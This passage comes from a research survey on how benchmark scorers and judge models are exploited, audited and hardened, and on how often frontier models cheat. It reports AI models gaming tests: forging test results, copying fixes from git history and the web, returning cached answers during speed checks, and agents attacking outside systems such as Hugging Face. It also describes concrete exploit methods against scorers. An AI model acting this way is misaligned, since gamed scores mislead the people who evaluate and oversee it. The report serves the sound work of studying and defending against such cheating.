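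*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found judge models a viable alternative to humans for basic checks of quality and security, but did not test whether they resist manipulation. That may be enough for comparing systems that have no opportunity or incentive to exploit the judge, but not for a public leaderboard or for training, where entrants or the model being trained can exploit any consistent error. The same caution applies to judges that review an agent's whole transcript, because *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that false claims of progress in the agent's reasoning can mislead them.

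Evaluators who rely on a judge should therefore publish its version, template and settings, and test it with blank, constant and template-like answers before others do. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, because the model's answers change as it learns. A more trusted scorer should mark some of the same answers. Adding more judges is a weak substitute because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

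Error rates also need a breakdown by type of question. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) describes a judge that wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on the judge's verdicts then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, and its overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the loss.

An accurate judge will still reward bad answers if its scoring criteria are flawed, so evaluators have to test the criteria separately from the judge. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested criteria that Claude Opus 5 had written for 45 hard cases. In 16 of them, an attacking model could exploit the criteria to earn a high score with an answer that broke the task's requirements.

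## Flaws in the scoring machinery, and how audits find and repair them

Unlike a judge model, a test suite can't mistake a blank answer for a good one, but its results are only as reliable as the files and programs it depends on. In many agent benchmarks, the agent being tested can change them.

### How SWE-bench can pass a broken repair

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from a software project and asks for a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The scorer applies the patch inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment, then runs the project's tests and reads the results they print. Before running the tests, it restores the test files that the benchmark lists, so an agent can't pass by editing those files.

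However, the scorer leaves any other new files in place. Python's standard test program automatically loads certain configuration files, which can change the results it reports. Wang and colleagues show that a nine-line file can make every test report a pass while the bug remains. The scorer reads the printed results correctly, but the agent was able to change the environment that produced them.

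The file doesn't depend on the bug, so an agent can submit it for every task. This constant policy passes all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which human reviewers had removed unreliable tasks, so the benchmark's floor score is 100%. As with AlpacaEval, this floor doesn't justify correcting honest agents' scores.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

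| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the container that holds the agent's patch |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena, a test of network management, published 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database tasks |
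| Judge prompt injection | The agent's answer can pass for instructions to the judge model | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any text that contains the right answer | On some WebArena tasks, a long list of numbers passes if the right one is among them |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some paths through the scoring code skip the check | MLE-bench doesn't count a crash in its scoring code as a failure |
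| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming tasks, reads the final score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench runs its database tasks with administrator rights |

The classes overlap, so the count for each one depends partly on labelling. For example, the paper uses SWE-bench Verified to illustrate isolation failure, but its main results list the benchmark under trust in untrusted output.

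Wang and colleagues turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist for benchmark makers, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. The questions include whether the scoring code runs outside the agent's container, whether crashed tasks still count towards the total, and whether a null agent scores zero on every task. The 19 refusal tasks in τ-bench would fail that last check. Reviewers are also meant to consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input the scorer reads. The checklist is closer to a security review than Zhu and colleagues' longer one, which covers validity in general.

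### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Answering 30 questions by hand for every new benchmark takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, which guides a coding agent (they used Anthropic's Claude Code) through an audit in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent finds the code that runs and scores the benchmark, lists every task, and maps each point where the tested system's output reaches the scorer.
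2. **Flaw scan.** It checks for the eight classes, with help from programs that search code for risky patterns. It records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a script that runs the benchmark in the official way and scores as high as possible without solving any task. It then checks the script against a set of rules. The script can't alter the benchmark before the run starts, and can use only information and actions that would be available to a tested model.

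In the third stage, auditors can measure success clearly by checking whether an exploit raises the score, which is much easier than confirming that a suspected flaw matters.

In the May 2026 paper, BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked only on the database tasks, which make up 300 of the 903. Posts from April 2026 cover different sets of 13 and 8 benchmarks, so their totals aren't comparable with these.

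The audit also reported 219 distinct flaws, but this total is a poor measure of how exposed any one benchmark is. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score. Many of the 219 were also not used in an exploit, so the audit did not confirm them with a higher score.

Two of the nine near-perfect scores look doubtful under BenchJack's own rules. In the WebArena exploit, a stand-in program replaced the tested model and also answered the requests meant for the judge model, which a tested model normally could not do. The MLE-bench exploit downloads the original competition data to reconstruct the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid agents from downloading files to cheat. The exploits for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, rely on neither method.

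### Would a model use these exploits?

One could object that these are ordinary software bugs. An auditor who has read the scoring code can exploit them, but the published score of a model that attempted the task as intended may still be sound.

BenchJack's results show that the scoring machinery can be exploited, but Wang and colleagues don't show that leading models use these exploits in normal evaluations. They accept that a model might find some of them hard to construct. However, they point out that models have repeatedly cheated on tests without being told to. That is a good reason to repair the flaws, but it doesn't tell us how much any particular score is inflated.

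The objection is weaker when the same kind of scorer supplies rewards for training. A model can then learn to exploit the scorer without anyone being dishonest, as with the model that learned to send its judge a stock phrase. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined transcripts that developers had used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each transcript because its patch passed the tests. Rajan could compare 873 of the patches with the correct fix by running both, and a reviewing model judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. One of the 60 recognised the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a stored table. No person labelled these cases. When a second model also reviewed the patches, both models called 6.4% wrong, and at least one called 10.5% wrong.

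### Patching and auditing again

Wang and colleagues also paired BenchJack with a second coding agent that tries to repair the flaws. After each round of patches, BenchJack audits the benchmark again for new exploits. A task is hackable if a system can pass it without doing the work.

| Benchmark | Hackable at first | Hackable after one round of patches |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
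| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |

(The paper's own list of benchmarks gives Terminal-Bench only 89 tasks.)

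The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack then found new ones, and the number of hackable tasks fell by more than half only for the last four benchmarks in the table. Over three rounds of patching, the share of hackable tasks on those four fell below 10%. It reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which means only that BenchJack could find no further exploits. Claude Code was both attacker and defender, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

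Some exploits that still worked after the first round were degenerate policies that did not tamper with the scorer. OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, includes impossible tasks, on which the agent should declare failure. At first, an agent could pass these by declaring failure immediately. The patch required it to take a few other actions first, so the new exploit was to wait a few times and then declare failure, which passed 29 tasks. On WebArena, one fixed answer containing every number from 0 to 999 and words such as "yes" and "no" passed 52 tasks.

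Benchmarks where the agent and the scorer share an environment were much harder to repair. In Terminal-Bench, the patched scorer put secret random codes around the test results to prevent forgery. But the agent still had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the program that executes test commands with one that wrote false results between the genuine codes. In SkillsBench, a clean-up step deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit used larger files.

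Each of these defences relies on software that the agent can alter before scoring begins. According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch will hold is whether the scorer's data comes from a different user account, process or container from the agent's. After one round of patches, 23% of tasks remained hackable in SWE-bench Pro, which interpreted the test results outside the agent's container and gave the container no network access. In SWE-bench Verified, where the patches mainly blocked certain file names and made the scorer stricter about the results it accepted, 80% remained hackable.

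Isolation can't protect answers that are available elsewhere. The patches to MLE-bench moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but the test items kept their original identifiers, so an agent could still look up the answers in public data. Preventing this requires changing the test items.

### Hackable tasks when the scorer is hidden

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can't read the scoring code. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, they audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections. They told three leading models to pass each task without solving it. A judge model reviewed the transcripts of passing attempts, and people checked some of its verdicts. The models hacked 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

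These counts aren't firm. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) had reported 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968 in June, including only 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers report 3,632 hacking transcripts and 238 hackable tasks in SETA, an automatically generated collection. The difference therefore lies in the Terminal-Bench family, where collections overlap, and may come from how each paper handled duplicates.

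Both figures are far below BenchJack's near-100%, mainly because the attackers in this audit knew less. BenchJack reads the scoring code and needs only one flaw that affects every task. The models in this audit had to find a way past each scorer from inside the task, and the audit doesn't count a task that none of them hacked, even if a flaw exists.

The share of tasks that can be hacked also depends on the attacker's ability. On a different set of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues gave each attacking model three attempts per task without showing it the scorer. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 hacked 87%. When Opus 5 could read the scorer's code, it hacked all 102. That share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model attacked and what it had access to.

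In an ordinary evaluation, the tested model usually can't see the scorer, so the 22% figure is more relevant. But much scoring code is public, and a model may have seen it in training or be able to find it online.

A single task often has several weaknesses. In one SETA task, the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these methods leaves the others available, so auditors need to attack the scorer again after each repair.

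### Separating the scorer and attacking it again

Zeng and colleagues automate this process, which they call verifier hardening ("verifier" is their word for the scorer):

1. **Separation.** A program runs a known correct solution in a disposable container and lists the files that it changes. From then on, the scorer runs in a fresh container and receives copies of only the listed files.
2. **Attack.** A model that can read the scorer's code gets three attempts to pass without doing the task.
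3. **Repair.** If an attack succeeds, a second agent changes the scorer, the agent's environment or the list of files.
4. **Validation.** A reviewing model checks that the repair hasn't changed the task. The known correct solutions must still pass, and so must a new solution from a model that hasn't seen the scorer. Otherwise the repair agent has to try again.

The cycle from attack to validation repeats up to 15 times. On Terminal-Bench, the attacker and the repair agent both used GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than the ones that later tested the result. The aim is to use today's models to prepare tests for stronger future ones. Access to the scorer's code helps make up for the attacker's weakness.

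The table shows the percentage of attempts at the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded. In the third column the attacker received no help, in the fourth it received descriptions of known exploits, and in the last it could read the scorer.

| Version of the benchmark | Honest solutions | Hacks without help | Hacks with known exploits | Hacks with the scorer's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
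| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separated only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Repaired only | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separating the scorer from the agent is enough to defeat most of the known exploits, because they work by replacing programs that the two used to share. Repairs alone do little against them. The June version of Zhong and colleagues' method, which didn't begin with separation, lowered the success rate of known exploits on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks only from 50% to 39%.

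Separation does little to stop an attacker who has read the scorer and can still craft output files that satisfy the checks. Repairs help more against such attackers, but Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts on the final version and hacked 72% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Some of the protection therefore depends on keeping the scorer secret. Zeng and colleagues plan to release their hardened scorers, which will let other researchers check them but will also let future attackers read them.

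A repair can also go too far and reject correct work. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the validation checks, Opus 5's rate of honest solutions fell to 71.2%. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but left out a file that another correct solution needed, and the mistake was found only when that solution was newly attempted. The June study had a similar problem on KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics chips. The study validated repairs against only the reference solution, so nobody noticed when a repair blocked a legitimate compilation method that the reference didn't use.

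KernelBench is also harder to isolate, because the scorer has to run the submitted program to measure its speed. One task was to average the values in a large table. The attacking model first found ways to corrupt and read the reference answers, and to alter the program that produced them. After repairs blocked these methods, it submitted a program that computed correct answers during the correctness check but returned zeros during the speed test.

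The next repair also checked the answers during the speed measurement. The attacking model then wrote a program that computed the answer once, stored it and returned it on every run, which worked because the input never changed. The final repair used a new input for each run, and three further attacks failed. Across 53 KernelBench tasks, hardening reduced Opus 5's unaided attack success rate from 93.1% to zero. When it had the scorer's code, it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts.

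### Checking the audits and the repairs

A system can also pass without tampering if the tests don't check enough. Rajan looked for this fault in 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by having models try to write wrong patches that still passed. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when both ran on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8%.

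The comparison with the reference fix matters because an attacker can solve a task by accident, and an audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would include these correct repairs. In the main experiment, the models could see part of the reference fix and were told not to copy it. When Rajan withheld that part from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of the model's 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be the reference fix.

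A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct, because a bug can have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers Sonnet 5.5's rate from 57.8% to 21.8%. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how many tasks a clearly wrong repair can pass, though it misses errors on inputs that the report doesn't mention.

Repairs need the same kind of check. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. A judge model also assessed whether the new tests blocked the exploits, and 30 of the 61 "yes" verdicts that could be checked by running the tests were wrong. In one version of the experiment, the judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. The sample is small, but running a test on a correct fix and on an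 exploit takes little effort, so there is little reason to rely on a judge when that is possible.

Zeng and colleagues' method already guards against the first of these mistakes by running correct solutions against every repair. Its attack success rates still depend on a judge's verdicts. In the original audit, people checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no false positives, which gives some support to the 22% figure.

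Even a thorough manual repair can leave incomplete tests behind. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.1 had only 2 hackable tasks out of 62. When instructed to attack Terminal-Bench's scoring machinery, the attacker succeeded only once, on a task that required a formal proof. These are low estimates, because the attacker had one attempt per task in each setting. The results still suggest that stopping agents from tampering with a scorer is easier than writing tests that catch every wrong solution.

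Estimates of how many real submissions pass undeservedly vary widely. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the software benchmark DeepSWE and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and runs. Rajan also required much stronger evidence before calling a patch wrong, so 0.9% is a lower bound.

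Other audits look for the opposite fault, in which a scorer rejects correct work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses a language model to find contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scorer and environment. One task in ScienceAgentBench required the agent to list drugs by their chemical structure in a standard notation, but the scorer checked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

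BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's makers confirmed, although experts had already reviewed the tasks several times. On 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, five models together found 83.3% of the problems that human experts had identified independently, for less than $15. BenchGuard can report faults that aren't real, so Tu and colleagues leave the final decision to experts. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to 168 benchmarks, using an auditing agent that can also run the code. According to Rajan, the agent flagged more than a quarter of the tasks.

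Submitting corrupted copies of correct answers can reveal scoring faults that attackers miss. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling numbers or deleting values, and submitted them to the scorers. Five scorers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong, and none of the attacking models had found any of these five faults. One scorer checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations the agent was supposed to find were missing.

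## How often capable models cheat on evaluations

The models that attacked benchmarks in those audits were told to, but models also cheat without being asked. A run counts as cheated if the system took, or tried to take, a route to the score that the evaluators meant to exclude. Published rates of cheated runs range from under 1% to nearly 80%, largely because evaluators set very different tasks and counted different things.

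### Cheating in ordinary runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests what leading models can do, published an early count in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on problems in programming and AI research, and counted attempts to exploit faults in the scoring code or subvert the setup of the task. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and kept the scorer from measuring the true running time.

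o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broader set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which comes to about 30% of runs, and on one of those problems o3 eventually did it every time. METR suggests that o3 cheated more there because it could read the whole scoring function. It adds that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and that the scaffolds differed.

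Part of the gap may also come from how closely METR looked for cheating. On HCAST, a judge model flagged suspicious transcripts for people to review. On RE-Bench, people first checked implausibly high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. Reading every run turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low.

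In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a count of cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Because the model is supposed to hack, what counts as cheating depends on the limits of each task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that aims to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. A judge model read each transcript, and the count includes failed attempts to cheat.

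All five models that AISI tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Developer | Cheated runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

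The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on), and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its judge model may have missed cases. The rates don't measure how much cheating inflates AISI's published results, because its staff also read transcripts by hand to exclude successful cheating from those results.

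AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks differences in training matter more. This is a reasonable reading of the table, but the table covers only five recent models from two companies. With 475 runs, a rate near 12% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

### Tasks with a planted shortcut

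The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, instead built tasks that give models an opportunity to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten categories of task. Most pair an assignment that calls for honest work with a honeypot, a planted clue that leads to a shortcut. In one task, the agent competes in a tournament to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata names a file that contains coordinates. Noticing the metadata is allowed, but trying to read the file is cheating.

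For eight of the categories, the score is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated. In software engineering, it is the percentage of tasks on which the agent cheated in at least one attempt. The tenth category, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts a forecast towards what the user believes or hopes. If a model gives an event a 40% chance but says 55% to a user who expects it to happen, it has moved 15 of the 60 points available and scores 25%.

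The overall index is the plain average of the ten category scores. This table shows it with four of the categories, all in per cent:

| Agent | Overall | Mathematics | Menial computation | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 43 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
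| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 100 | 34 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 100 | 93 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 15 |

A low average can include a high rate in one category. Claude Opus 5.5 has by far the lowest index of these models, at 11.2%, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* calls it the most trustworthy. More than half of that 11.2% comes from mathematics, where the task is to prove an open conjecture and the model went for a planted file with a claimed proof in 62% of runs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

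Cheating rates, like capability scores, depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Each agent in the table ran in its developer's own scaffold. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to a general-purpose scaffold, its average cheating rate over the nine categories other than sycophancy rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. On the writing and drawing tasks, it went from never cheating to always cheating.

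### Why CheatBench's rates are so much higher than AISI's

No model appears in both tables, so some of the difference may come from the models, but the tasks probably matter more. In many of CheatBench's tasks, honest work can't succeed, and the agent isn't told this. In the drawing competition, every valid entry stays in sixth place. The protein design checker accepts only a few planted sequences. In a puzzle where the agent has to count about a thousand jigsaw pieces, the checker rejects the true count and accepts an eight-digit number from a planted file.

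An honest agent in these tasks has to accept failing, sometimes repeatedly, while the answer sits in a nearby file. CheatBench therefore comes closer to measuring what a model does when honest work keeps failing than how often it cheats on an average job. The most extreme behaviour AISI saw also came from a task that couldn't be solved, in that case because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

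Phan and colleagues tried to avoid obviously impossible tasks, because an agent might conclude that such a task is broken and try to repair it. Some agents may have concluded this anyway after a checker repeatedly rejected their careful attempts.

CheatBench also defines cheating more broadly. An agent counts as cheating if it reads just the first line of a planted answer file, even if it never uses what it read and later tells the user about it. The "menial computation" category includes an interview in which the agent must factor a large number without code, and writing any program to do this counts as cheating. Six of the nine agents cheated in every run of that category. Ignoring a ban on code is a violation, but a milder one than breaking into the scorer.

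The software engineering category is the closest to an ordinary benchmark. Its twenty tasks come from SWE-bench Pro and can be solved honestly. The only lure is that the real fix can be found in the project's history and on the web. The median score of the nine agents is 10%, which is within AISI's range, although three score 50% or more.

CheatBench gives some evidence that capability may affect how often models cheat. On matched examples from four tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and cheated less often once they had found one. The older models still cheated on some tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 95% of its photograph runs but only 5% of its protein designs. The models AISI tested are closer in ability, so a similar trend among them could easily go undetected.

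### Fixes copied from a project's history

SWE-bench and its successors test agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed. Software projects record every change, usually in a system called git. If the agent's container includes changes made after the bug report, the agent can look up the official fix and copy it.

IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model released at the start of 2026, benefited from access to later changes in a project's history. Its developer, IQuestLab, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but outside readers of the transcripts it had published noticed the model searching for those changes. A technical review titled *IQuest-Coder-V1* traces the fault to outdated containers that still held them. IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%. IQuestLab's own page, also titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*, now gives only the lower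 figure and doesn't explain the correction, but still offers the transcripts.

The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later changes from their containers, but that doesn't fix the copies other companies had already downloaded. The software company Cursor was still using such copies when it ran its own audit.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, another developer of coding models. A model in training gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, reaching roughly 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped in the same way, so the team suspected reward hacking, and found that the model was reading fixes from the project's history.

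Removing the later history stopped only the simplest method. The agent then looked for the project on GitHub, where most of these projects are published. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the evaluation needed it to install software, and an agent can have good reasons to read code there. When Poolside did block it, the agent tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and collections of published software packages. Not all of these attempts succeeded. Adams and colleagues conclude that changes to the benchmark can't fully solve the problem as long as the agent has internet access, which many tasks require.

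Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor in which a model reviewed 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at its highest effort setting. In 63% of its successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out, usually from the public web and less often from the project's history.

Jain then sealed off both sources and ran the benchmark again:

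| Model | Open access | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, but its own model came out worst, so bias in Cursor's favour is less of a concern.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs with open access, but its score fell by only about 14 points in the sealed test, from 87.1% to 73%. With open access, it solved about 32% of all tasks without retrieving the fix (37% of 87.1%). If we ignore random variation between runs, it could evidently repair roughly three in four of the bugs whose fixes it had looked up. The share of cheated runs is therefore a poor guide to how much cheating inflates a score. Even 14 points may be an overestimate,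 since sealing off the web also removes legitimate help.

### Does "cheating" imply intent?

AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, whereas a person who cheats has usually broken a rule knowingly to gain an advantage. Intent doesn't affect whether a score is valid, but it matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

The evidence is mixed on whether models know they are breaking a rule when they cheat. METR showed o3 a plan to cheat that o3 had made and asked whether it adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, but on some other tasks it reliably said that what it had done was fine. The models AISI tested didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

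Answers given afterwards are weak evidence either way. o3's "no" shows that it can recognise a plan as cheating when asked, but not that this judgment played any part in writing the plan.

Reasoning recorded during the run should be better evidence, but it is often missing. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions AISI classed as cheating, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases.

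A few transcripts show more clearly that a model judged an act to be wrong before doing it. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After the checker rejected seven designs, the model searched for a colleague's files. According to a summary of its reasoning, it thought that it shouldn't look at or copy the colleague's work, because that would misrepresent its own abilities. It opened the colleague's file in its next command.

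In other cases, the instructions explain much of the cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent plays chess and can consult an off-limits chess program. In the original prompt, the evaluators said they wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. Under this prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the program in 90% of 20 games. When the prompt instead described playing "with other players", the rate fell to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Many of the original cases therefore look more like reasonable guesses about what an impossible request meant than like dishonesty.

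It is also unclear whether looking up a fix counts as cheating. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug would often be glad if it found the official fix. Poolside's team found an agent that had read a published program for a similar but different problem, and declined to call this cheating because relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic skill in software engineering.

### Habit or pursuit of the score

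Even when a model plainly breaks a rule, it may be acting out of habit. Training by trial and error reinforces whatever earned reward, so if searching for answer files has often earned reward, the model will search for them again, whether or not it now aims at anything. Alternatively, the model may have learned to treat a high score as a goal, and cheat when that looks like the best way to get one.

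METR takes cheating in its evaluations as a sign of what a model learned to do for reward during training, because the model receives no reward for its score in the evaluations themselves. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it assumed were available, although the evaluators had provided none. METR counted these runs as cheating because the behaviour looked like something training had instilled. The behaviour fits a trained habit well, but a model that wanted the score and wrongly believed the answers were there would have done the same.

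The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 seems to fit better with the reading that the agents pursue a score. OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards, and agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Decoder describes the aim as obtaining a benchmark's solution, but METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Studying a scorer would help a system that pursues a score, but training could also have rewarded the habit of inspecting scorers, so the incident doesn't settle which reading is right.

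The two readings do make different predictions, which experiments could test:

| Change to the evaluation | If cheating is a habit | If the score is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut no longer raises the score, and the model knows it | The model often takes it anyway | The model stops taking it |
| The routes that paid off in training are closed | The model repeats them or gives up | The model looks for new ones |
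| Honest work becomes the easier way to the same score | The model still often cheats | The model works honestly |

The top row, which is the most informative, applies Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which is whether a system changes its policy when its actions have different effects. None of the studies here varied those effects.

Poolside's agent provides some evidence of what models do when a route to cheating is closed. It moved from the project's history to GitHub and then to web archives. A single fixed trick can't explain this, but a broader habit of searching for existing solutions could, and a model trained on the web has seen all of those places.

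EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* ran a cleaner experiment by training models on some exploits and testing them on others, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits considerably more often, but Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. What a model learns from being rewarded for cheating therefore varies between model families, and the right way to interpret its behaviour might vary too.

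Models' reactions to suspicion and to warnings complicate both readings. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, compared with 62.3% of the others. One might expect a system that pursued its score carefully to hold back if it suspected a trap. But these figures pool all the models, and those that cheat most may also voice suspicion most often. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's index from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. Astra's drop is hard to explain by a rigid habit or an overriding goal. It suggests that Astra gives some weight to what the user wants, at least when the user states it.

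## Detecting, preventing and counting cheated runs

Telling a model not to cheat works much better on some models than on others, so evaluators need other methods too. They can search transcripts for cheating, plant shortcuts that only a cheating model would use, or remove ways to cheat. Some runs will probably be cheated anyway, and evaluators must decide how to score them.

### Reading the transcripts

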